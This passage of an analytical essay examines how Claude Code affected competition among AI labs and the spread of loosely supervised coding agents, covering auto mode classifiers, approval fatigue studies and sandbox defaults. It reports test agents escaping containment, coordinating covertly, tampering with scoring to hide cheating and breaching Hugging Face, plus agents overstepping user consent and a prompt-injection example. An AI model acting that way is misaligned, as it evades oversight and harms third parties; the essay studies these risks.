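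The Information later reported that Google was reorganising the team, which had begun as a short-term group, to change how the company trains its models for coding and other office work, such as making presentations. OpenAI's 2025 sprint had been an effort to release a product, whereas Google was changing how it trains its models because a competitor's agent was better. That is much closer to what people fear when they talk about speeding up a race.

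### What rivals would have done anyway

Zeff found that OpenAI already had small groups working on coding agents by December 2024, two months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code. Google and Cognition had also shown coding agents by then. OpenAI would very probably have released some kind of coding agent in 2025 even without Claude Code.

Customer demand also gave AI companies a reason to build coding tools. Cursor's rapid growth showed that programmers would pay for AI help. Tech Brew quoted Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that business customers bring OpenAI larger and more predictable revenue and that the return on coding tools is easier to see. OpenAI had only recently begun to put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT, and Google has far more experience in advertising. OpenAI therefore had good reason to turn to coding even without a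 threat from a rival.

Coding also suits the way companies now train models. In reinforcement learning, a program can score a model's code by running tests on it, millions of times, without a person reading the answers. Advice on a marriage or a marketing plan is much harder to score. Any lab looking for work on which its models could improve quickly would have ranked software near the top.

Given these facts, Claude Code probably affected when OpenAI acted more than whether it acted. Long-run market trends do not easily explain the sprint team's deadline of a few weeks, which was set right after Anthropic's preview. OpenAI plausibly released its coding agents some months earlier than it otherwise would have, but nobody has evidence that the gap was years.

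Cursor's growth was not entirely independent of Anthropic, though, because its product ran partly on Anthropic's models. If Claude Code had never launched, OpenAI would still have seen from Cursor's growth that there was money in coding. But if Anthropic had never existed, Cursor would have had to rely on other companies' models, and its early growth might have been slower. Critics who object to Anthropic's existence usually have this second scenario in mind, and the company's total effect on the race may well be larger than the effect of any one launch.

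Rivals also seem to have reacted more strongly to Claude Code's success than to its release. Simo's speech and Brin's memo came more than a year after the preview, when Anthropic was winning business customers. If Anthropic had waited three months to launch and then done equally well, OpenAI and Google would probably have been about as alarmed three months later. A cautious lab that wants to avoid provoking its competitors would therefore have to accept a smaller share of the market, not just delay a launch. But Anthropic's strategy depends on customers rewarding the company.

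The reactions differ in what they accelerated, and in how surely Anthropic caused them.

| Reaction | Did Anthropic prompt it? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sprint, spring 2025 | Probably; the timing fits closely, though work on agents had begun | Earlier release |
| Bid for Windsurf, 2025 | Unclear; Cursor is an equally good explanation | Willingness to spend more on coding |
| Free plans for open-source maintainers, March 2026 | Almost certainly | Cheaper access for a small group |
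| OpenAI's refocusing, including the end of Sora, 2026 | In large part, along with Gemini and the pull of business revenue | Staff and computing power moved to agents; possibly earlier capability |
| Computer use in Codex, April 2026 | Probably in part | Earlier or wider release of an existing ability |
| Google's strike team, 2026 | Largely, on the accounts of people inside Google | Staff moved to coding; possibly earlier capability |

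Sora is the hardest of these to classify because closing it freed computing power for other uses without adding to OpenAI's total. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted that power for training and running its other models. The dangers that worry Anthropic come mainly from capable general-purpose systems and agents, and very little from a tool for making short videos. Moving computing power from video to language models can therefore bring those dangers closer even if OpenAI's total budget stays the same.

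How much closer depends on figures that OpenAI has not published. Suppose, for illustration, that Sora used 5% of the company's computing power and the language models used 60%. Giving the language models all of Sora's share would increase their computing power by a twelfth. That would help noticeably, but it would be small compared with the growth OpenAI already plans, reportedly spending about $750 billion on computing through 2030.

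The evidence that Anthropic's agents increased total investment in AI is much weaker. OpenAI plans to spend on data centres, custom chips, consumer devices and robots, and it would have spent heavily anyway because of Gemini's progress. Claude Code showed investors and executives that agents can earn billions of dollars, which must have made larger budgets easier to defend. Nobody has worked out how much of the spending would disappear without it.

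### Coding agents that help to build AI

Unlike most products, a coding agent can help the company that sells it build the next one. Engineers at an AI lab spend much of their time writing software to prepare training data, run experiments, test models and keep thousands of chips working together. If an agent does some of this work, the lab may finish its next model sooner, and that model will probably be a better coding agent. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, recursive self-improvement.

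Brin pushed Google's engineers to catch up, telling employees that stronger coding skills were a step towards AI that can improve itself. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quotes The Information's description of the end goal as "AI takeoff". It explains that a coding agent, combined with AI that can solve mathematical problems and run experiments, might one day automate much of AI researchers' work.

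The strike team's first priority was Google's own code, which looks very different from the public code usually used in training. A model trained on it would reveal trade secrets, so Google could not sell the model, but could use it to speed up its own research and later release a better public one. Competition over a product had thus led Google to work on a system that outsiders might never see. Brin was already particularly interested in self-improving AI and would surely have pursued it without Anthropic, but Anthropic seems to have made it urgent.

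Altman similarly connects coding agents with more general AI. OpenAI moved people and computing power into Codex, ChatGPT Work and Astra, a model meant to behave like a lasting digital colleague. In a demonstration that TIME attended, 16 AI agents worked together on a research-level mathematics problem. Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", called that "very AGI-like", and predicted that OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. He was also promoting a product, so the prediction is better evidence of OpenAI's goals than of how close it was to reaching them.

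In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase. Its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude's share had been in the low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025. One engineer had not written a line of code in five months.

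Anthropic cautioned that lines of code are an imperfect measure of how much work gets done. An agent can write a thousand lines where a good programmer would have written two hundred, and someone then has to check and maintain them. The two headline figures are also hard to reconcile. If engineers ship eight times as much code and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, people would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as they did before they had the agent. Claude's share would have to be 87.5% for the human part to stay level, so either the true share is well above 80% or the two figures count somewhat different things.

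Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the time a project needs and becomes *k* times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

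With *k* = 8, a project goes about 1.3 times as fast if coding takes a quarter of the time, and about 1.8 times as fast if it takes half. The gain is larger if agents also learn to plan and interpret experiments, which is why Brin wanted to combine coding with mathematics and research. A shortage of chips would still limit the gain.

Other companies report the same trend with different measures. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, put the AI-written share of its code at around 50% in the spring of 2026, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, while Anthropic said it wrote almost all of its code with AI assistance. Accepting a few suggestions counts as assistance, so the gap between the two companies may be smaller than it looks.

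OpenAI went further in an internal experiment, building a product with no hand-written code. The team started with an empty folder in late August 2025. Five months later, the product had about a million lines of code and the team had opened roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about ten a day, though early progress was slower than expected. Codex also wrote the first version of the instructions for agents working on the project. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, soon had internal benefits similar to any that Anthropic gained from Claude Code.

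Labs can get most of this benefit without selling an agent. Anthropic's staff could have used Claude Code privately, just as Google's engineers use internal models. A public launch also brings in revenue to buy more chips, and it shows rivals what they lack. Google's response suggests that the second effect was real. That response is the strongest public evidence that Anthropic's agents may have brought more powerful AI nearer, though nobody has yet shown that Google trained a particular model sooner as a result.

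### Did haste cost safety?

Racing to release a product does the most harm if companies drop precautions to save time. Critics have accused OpenAI of doing this over two events in 2026, but neither event proves it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for its coding agent, without required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as "high" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers. If the group was right, OpenAI might have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

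OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined strong cybersecurity abilities with the capacity to work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It acknowledged the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is mainly about how to read one sentence in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's reading may be what the company intended, but a company can clarify an ambiguous rule before a release, and OpenAI explained its interpretation only when the model came out. Competition with Claude Code gave OpenAI a motive not to wait, but the complaint establishes nothing more on this point, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI had planned to add the safeguards and dropped them to save time.

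The more serious event came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) summarises two investigations, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. More than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and over 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim was to learn how to tamper with the test's automatic scoring so that it would not detect their cheating. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible.

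Some OpenAI staff, who would know about the pressure they were under, reportedly blamed the Hugging Face breach on a rush to ship. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it missed early signals that could have led it to respond sooner. The agents had turned a piece of OpenAI's software into their message board and then used an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. A company under less pressure might have stopped the test when it found the message board.

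Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out how well they could hack without them. Measuring a model's most dangerous abilities this way is a normal part of safety testing, so the decision is not in itself a sign of haste. But the test's design does not explain why OpenAI was so slow to notice the attack. With the safeguards reduced, OpenAI needed better monitoring and stronger containment.

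Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. This counts against the idea that OpenAI had the accident because it was chasing Anthropic, since Anthropic had similar accidents. The disclosures are still compatible with the broader claim that competition made every lab hurry, including the leader. A shared failure to understand how capable the new agents were would also explain the incidents.

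The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, could not determine whether haste was to blame. OpenAI gave them six days at its offices, limited their inquiry to the attack on Hugging Face, and did not let them use the internal model that was largely responsible for starting it. It had also failed to keep about 10% of the logs of the agents' actions. To blame haste, the investigators would need evidence of a decision, such as a manager postponing a monitoring system to meet a launch date, and their inquiry did not cover how OpenAI set its schedule.

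OpenAI then froze or slowed some research, delayed Astra and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it tested stronger protections. Altman told TIME that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". Anthropic paused its riskiest tests after its own incidents. OpenAI was well behind Anthropic in revenue when it accepted these delays, so the pressure to catch up had not made slowing down impossible, though OpenAI slowed down only after a break-in at another company.

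## Whether the launches made unsupervised use normal

Anthropic's critics worry about how its agents affect users as well as rivals. They fear normalisation, a change in what users, employers and developers treat as ordinary. Wider use is not enough to show this change, since a million programmers could run Claude Code every day and still read each command first. Greater ability is not enough either, because users may still check every ten minutes on a model that can work alone for hours. Unsupervised use is normal once programmers can leave an agent running over lunch without having to justify it, and their colleagues consider reading every command unnecessarily slow.

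The argument that Anthropic helped bring this about has three premises:

1. When a lab known for caution sells an agent that can work alone, people take this as a sign that letting it do so is acceptable.
2. They then supervise their agents less.
3. Once colleagues, deadlines and tools have adjusted, the new expectations are hard to reverse.

The evidence on the second premise is fairly good because researchers have measured supervision directly. They know much less about whether Anthropic's reputation caused the change or whether anyone could reverse it.

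### From permission prompts to auto mode

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code initially could read files freely by default but needed the user's approval to change them, run a command or use the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were programmers, who could judge such requests.

Users could reduce the number of permission prompts. According to documentation Anthropic had online in mid-2025, answering "Yes, don't ask again" to a shell command approved that command permanently for the project. For file edits, the same answer lasted until the session ended. Users could also avoid all prompts by starting the program with an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations, and the option's name makes the danger clear. But because a careful company had built the option into its own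 product, users could also take it as a sign that working without prompts was acceptable.

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, which its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents as a replacement for constant approval. Inside it, Claude can run commands and edit the project's files without asking, but it cannot change files elsewhere or connect to servers the user has not approved. Permission prompts fell by 84%. This did not reduce protection, because the sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is true only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

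Auto mode, which followed in March 2026, gives the job of approving actions to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude reads files and edits those inside the project without any check.
2. Riskier actions, such as most shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the action at more length and decides.
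4. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a preview for Team customers, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In late October, the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

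The August change was a larger step than it may appear, because it applied to everyone who had never chosen a default, including careful users who had been content with the prompts. In March, Anthropic had written that auto mode was meant mainly for people who were already skipping permissions, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Users can switch back, and a company's administrators can turn auto mode off, but the prompts are no longer the default.

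### Prompts that people stop reading

Anthropic made the change because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests when there are so many. The company noticed the problem within weeks of launching Claude Code. In spring 2026 it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic also noted that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to single commands, although plans are also easier to have an opinion about and people often reject them as a matter of taste.

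An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more convincing. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught just six that auto mode missed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the total only to 943. Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

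The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so programmers protecting their employer's database might do better. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can run for longer. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from an outside experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

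Part of the problem is that approval prompts can tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and another 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means agreeing to whatever the script contains.

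If people approve nearly everything, replacing them with a classifier can increase protection. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the difference is in the direction Anthropic claims.

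In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had overstepped. With so few real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later helped Anthropic find more gaps, and the miss rate on Apollo's deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

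A single classifier also makes the same mistakes for everyone who uses it, while tired people make different ones. Users who never see the requests learn less about what the agent does. Auto mode can therefore make each session safer while making unsupervised use more normal.

### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how supervision changes with experience. The researchers sampled 500,000 Claude Code sessions and almost a million actions by agents that customers ran through the API. Staff couldn't read the data under privacy rules, so Claude classified it.

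Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong, and were not necessarily giving up oversight.

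That is a reasonable interpretation, but the rise in interruptions does not fully replace the lost approvals. Approving each command gives a user the chance to stop any of them, while a user who interrupts 9% of turns lets the other 91% run and may or may not have been watching. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were mostly managing the quality of the work, which is useful supervision but may not catch a quiet leak of passwords.

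The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, although it then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggested that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

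On the API, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot.

A company can directly observe what millions of customers do, which surveys cannot. But Anthropic had no comparison group, so it could not tell whether people trusted Claude Code because of who made it or would have treated any agent the same way. The experienced users were also unusually active. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such enthusiasts may have disliked approval prompts from the start.

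Claude Code used to require manual approval by default, so users who changed the setting could only make it more permissive. Anthropic acknowledged that part of the shift might be people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. It also used the findings to argue against rules that would require human approval of every action. That argument may well be right, but it also suits a company that sells agents.

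### What outside researchers found

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, which allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's study.

| Measure | Anthropic, to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
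| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |
| More common: Claude's questions or users' interruptions | Claude's questions | Users' interruptions |

The last row matters because Anthropic presented Claude's questions as an important form of oversight. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users have to notice more of the problems themselves.

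They also found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than 50% within months. Users in these sessions still interrupted, corrected or rejected the agent's work in roughly half of all turns, about as often as everyone else. Despite these frequent objections, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in their code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves.

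Checking the code an agent writes is also different from checking its actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about both. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to check requests less, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

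Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

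Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners directly about change over time. Of these, 34% said they had become less careful with permission requests, and 21% approved them by default. One explained that reading them defeats the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act with full administrator rights. By their own account, people have relaxed about routine requests but kept some firm limits.

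Public settings files can be used to check these self-reports. UpGuard, a security company, analysed 18,470 files in which Claude Code users had recorded their permissions, and reported that one developer in five allowed high-risk actions without oversight (*1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access*, 2026). UpGuard sells protection against such risks, and people who publish their private settings may be less careful than most. But Anthropic's own figures for June 2026 are higher. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

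Other evidence suggests that many developers kept supervising their agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observations of 13 experienced developers and a survey of 99, found that they planned the work, supervised it actively and did not let agents run completely on their own. A year later, 57% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The two samples are too different to show a trend, but they suggest that by late 2026 it had become normal to approve actions without much thought, and that most developers had not stopped watching altogether.

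Only one of these results directly addresses whether a lab's reputation matters. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. This fits the first premise, but the question combined reputation with respondents' own experience with the tool. A developer who has watched Claude behave well for six months has a better reason to relax oversight than one who has only heard that Anthropic is careful.

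### When employers expect it

An employer can turn a personal habit into an expectation. The Decoder reported that when Brin was pushing Google to catch up in coding, he required every Gemini engineer to use the company's internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Google also ranked teams by how much they used its coding tool, Jetski, and Meta tracked how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) its staff used.

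These rules encourage unsupervised use even though they only require people to use agents, because approving each step is least practical on complex tasks. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding out what an agent did wrong also gets no credit for it in a ranking based on use. Some employers have gone further, including Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic cites, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

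Anthropic has changed its own standards too. In *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, the company wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected "out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now describes such access as routine, explaining that better safeguards have made failures less likely and that forgoing agents now means giving up more. Those may be good reasons, but the change also shows that normalisation can happen inside a company whose staff work on AI risk.

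Reversing such a change would be hard. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. That difference may only reflect the most productive teams adopting auto mode first, but a manager who has planned around the higher output will not easily give it up.

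Microsoft's case shows that a company can drop Anthropic's agent and still use coding agents. In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers could use both Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), Microsoft then announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and told them to move to Copilot CLI. By that point, withdrawing Claude Code could not have returned Microsoft to working without such agents.

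The software engineer Addy Osmani describes the resulting norm in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. A developer gives the agent a limited task and stays close enough to interrupt, but is "mostly not involved". Osmani calls this the centre of gravity in software engineering. At this level, people rely more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, and less on watching it work.

### OpenClaw and demand without a trusted lab

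Defenders of Anthropic can reply that people would have developed these habits anyway. People learned to click through browser warnings and phone permissions long before Claude Code. Any company whose agent asked for approval dozens of times an hour would have caused the same approval fatigue.

OpenClaw is the best evidence for the view that many people wanted an agent that could act for them and did not need a cautious company to tell them it was acceptable. Peter Steinberger, an independent developer, released this open-source personal agent in late 2025 without a large lab's safety team behind it, and by January 2026 it was hugely popular. One critic in Fortune's *What OpenAI's OpenClaw hire says about the future of AI agents* (2026) called it "fundamentally insecure and flawed", but developers adopted it quickly, and OpenAI soon hired Steinberger.

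But Anthropic did influence OpenClaw. The project was first called Clawdbot, a play on Claude's name, and was renamed after Anthropic objected. The AI Daily Brief attributed its sudden growth partly to people realising over the winter how much had changed with new models and tools like Claude Code. The project recommended Claude Opus 4.5 as its default model, according to Cloud Wars, and its users described it as "Claude with hands". OpenClaw's growth shows that demand could spread without Anthropic's approval, but not what demand would have been if Anthropic had never released an agent.

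Broader data have the same limitation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents. Judging by downloads, tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools for operating a computer or browser drove much of the increase. The shift reached far beyond one company's customers, but all the tools used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI to other software that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An agent that can make changes may also still have a person supervising it.

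Demand and better models would probably have made loosely supervised coding agents common by late 2026 anyway. Anthropic's clearest contribution was to make working without permission prompts the official default, with a classifier as protection, after it found that many users of its leading coding agent were ignoring or disabling the prompts. Another company might have kept the prompts and left users to skip them unofficially, which would have looked more cautious but, if Anthropic's experiment is a fair guide, protected people less.

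The August 2026 change also made it possible to measure the influence of a default. Anthropic moved individual and Team customers to auto mode but kept Enterprise customers on the old setting for the time being. The company could compare how often each group interrupted Claude or reviewed its work before and after the switch, and estimate how much less closely people supervise when a lab they trust tells them they no longer need to approve each step.

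## Which safety defaults spread to other companies' agents

A change to Claude Code's defaults directly affects only the people who use Claude Code. For a race to the top, rivals have to change their own products in response. But two agents can have the same setting for many reasons, and four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Anthropic adopted the practice before its rival did.
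2. Something shows that the rival was responding to Anthropic, such as a public statement or an unusually close copy.
3. Ordinary security practice, customers or the law would probably not have led the rival to the same setting.
4. The rival kept the setting once it became commercially inconvenient.

If Anthropic was not the first to adopt a practice, it cannot have started it, though it may have made it more popular. Ruling out other causes is hardest, because it requires guessing whether the practice would have spread if Anthropic had not adopted it. How long a copied safeguard lasts also matters, because a rival that drops it after a few months has protected few people.

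### Asking before acting

The table compares the default settings of four coding agents, as close to their launches as the documentation allows. The settings for Cursor come from its release notes for December 2024 and early 2025. Those for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Manage permissions and security* as it stood on 25 May 2025, three days after the general release. Those for Codex CLI come from an early OpenAI manual, and those for Gemini CLI come from Google's *Core concepts*, which dates from after that agent's launch.

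| Agent | File edits | Commands | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Saves them without asking | Asks first | Searches the web without asking |
| Claude Code | Asks first | Asks first | Asks before fetching a page; blocks two common download commands |
| Codex CLI | Asks first | Asks first | Blocks it for commands on a Mac |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | Asks first | No block on commands the user approves |

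Anthropic did not start the practice of having agents ask before they run commands. Ten weeks before the Claude Code preview, Cursor (2024) announced a "Yolo Mode" that let its agent run terminal commands by itself, which implies that the agent otherwise had to ask.

Anthropic had a stricter rule than Cursor about file edits, and the two terminal agents that followed, from OpenAI and Google, had the same rule as Anthropic's. This is the best evidence of influence in the table. Engadget's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models are all about 'thinking with images'* also introduced Codex CLI as a coding agent "à la Claude Code". But OpenAI and Google could have arrived at the rule independently, because there is a reason for it in any terminal agent. Cursor's users watch the changes appear in an editor and can go back to a saved checkpoint, whereas someone working in a terminal may not see what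 changed unless the agent shows it first.

OpenAI relaxed the rule within four months of launching Codex. By late August 2025, Codex could edit files and run commands in the user's working folder without asking, though it still needed approval to go outside the folder or use the network. The company wrote in *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) that it had "chosen a powerful default" and recommended a read-only mode for folders without version control, where a user cannot easily restore an earlier copy.

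Anthropic kept its permission prompts for longer. In March 2026, about seven months after OpenAI's change, Anthropic still described Claude Code's default, which required users to approve every file write and every command, as "purposefully conservative". OpenAI made its change while Anthropic still had the stricter default, which suggests that OpenAI was not following Anthropic's example on caution.

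The term "YOLO" for turning off the prompts did spread, and it seems to have come from Cursor. Google calls its version YOLO mode, and OpenAI accepts "yolo" as a short name for the option that removes both approvals and the sandbox. By September 2026, Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) treated the term as common usage among developers. OpenAI's full name for the option, "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", resembles Anthropic's "dangerously-skip-permissions". This may be the closest that any of these settings comes to a direct copy, although programmers were putting "dangerously" in the names of risky functions long before either product existed.

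### The sandbox came from OpenAI first

Codex CLI launched with a sandbox, at least on Apple computers. Willison looked through the code that afternoon and found that the sandbox relied on a little-known, poorly documented part of macOS. Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, almost six months after Codex CLI launched.

A coding agent may read a file containing a hidden instruction to upload the user's passwords. With Claude Code's original settings, the user saw a permission prompt and had to notice that something was wrong. Codex's sandbox blocked the connection, so the upload failed even if the user was not paying attention. The sandbox was less convenient, however, because many harmless jobs, such as installing a software package, also need the network.

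OpenAI's early protection had a large gap on Linux. In its manual, OpenAI promised that every command in "Full Auto", the mode without prompts, would run offline and inside the working folder. Further down, it admitted that Linux had no sandbox by default and advised users to set up a container themselves. By August 2025 OpenAI had added a Linux sandbox. OpenAI says the cloud version of Codex, which already worked offline by default, also deletes any stored passwords before the agent starts.

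The same four tests only weakly support the conclusion that OpenAI influenced Anthropic here. OpenAI was first, and the two sandboxes work in similar ways, but Anthropic had already recommended virtual machines for computer use in October 2024. By May 2025 it also offered Claude Code users a ready-made container with a firewall that blocked all but a short list of sites. Freitag, a software developer, noticed that Claude Code seemed to run some harmless commands in an undocumented macOS sandbox whenever it skipped a prompt. Anthropic was probably moving towards sandboxes anyway, and Codex may have sped this up.

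Anthropic adopted the sandbox but did not make it the default. Claude Code users have to switch it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. An older Google settings page also lists Gemini CLI's sandbox as off by default. Inventive HQ's *AI coding CLI sandbox approval modes compared* says it turns on automatically in YOLO mode, so users who have turned off approval prompts still have some protection. On a Mac, though, the standard profile in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* allows network access, so it limits damage to files but does little to stop an agent from sending data out.

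The code editor Zed takes an approach closer to OpenAI's. Its agent starts in a sandbox and asks the user for permission only when it needs to act outside it.

OpenAI and Google also made their designs easier to copy. Codex CLI was OpenAI's first significant open-source tool since 2019 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*), and Gemini CLI is also open source. The developers of Qwen Code, another agent, started from Google's code and kept a similar set of permission modes. By contrast, a company that wants to imitate Claude Code mostly has to work from how the product behaves.

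### Letting a model approve the actions

Other companies' agents also have features much like Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier decides on the user's behalf. In June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic's preview, Cursor added a mode that sorts an agent's actions into three groups. According to CodePipelines' *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026), actions on an approved list run immediately, and actions that can safely run in a sandbox do so. A classifier handles the rest and can approve an action, suggest another approach or ask the user.

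OpenAI has a similar feature, in which a second Codex agent reviews risky actions by the first. The reviewer looks for leaks of private data, attempts to find passwords, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive acts the user could not undo. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy and lets companies edit it. Cursor uses OpenAI's name for the feature, "auto-review", rather than Anthropic's, so it may have taken the idea from either company or both.

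Customers of all three companies wanted agents to run for longer and were tired of approval prompts. Once models were good enough to judge another model's commands, it was an obvious step to use them for this. Anthropic may have made this happen sooner, and its published error rates gave rivals a benchmark. But this safeguard also saves users time, so its spread is weak evidence of whether rivals will copy one that puts them at a disadvantage.

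### Agents that click and buy

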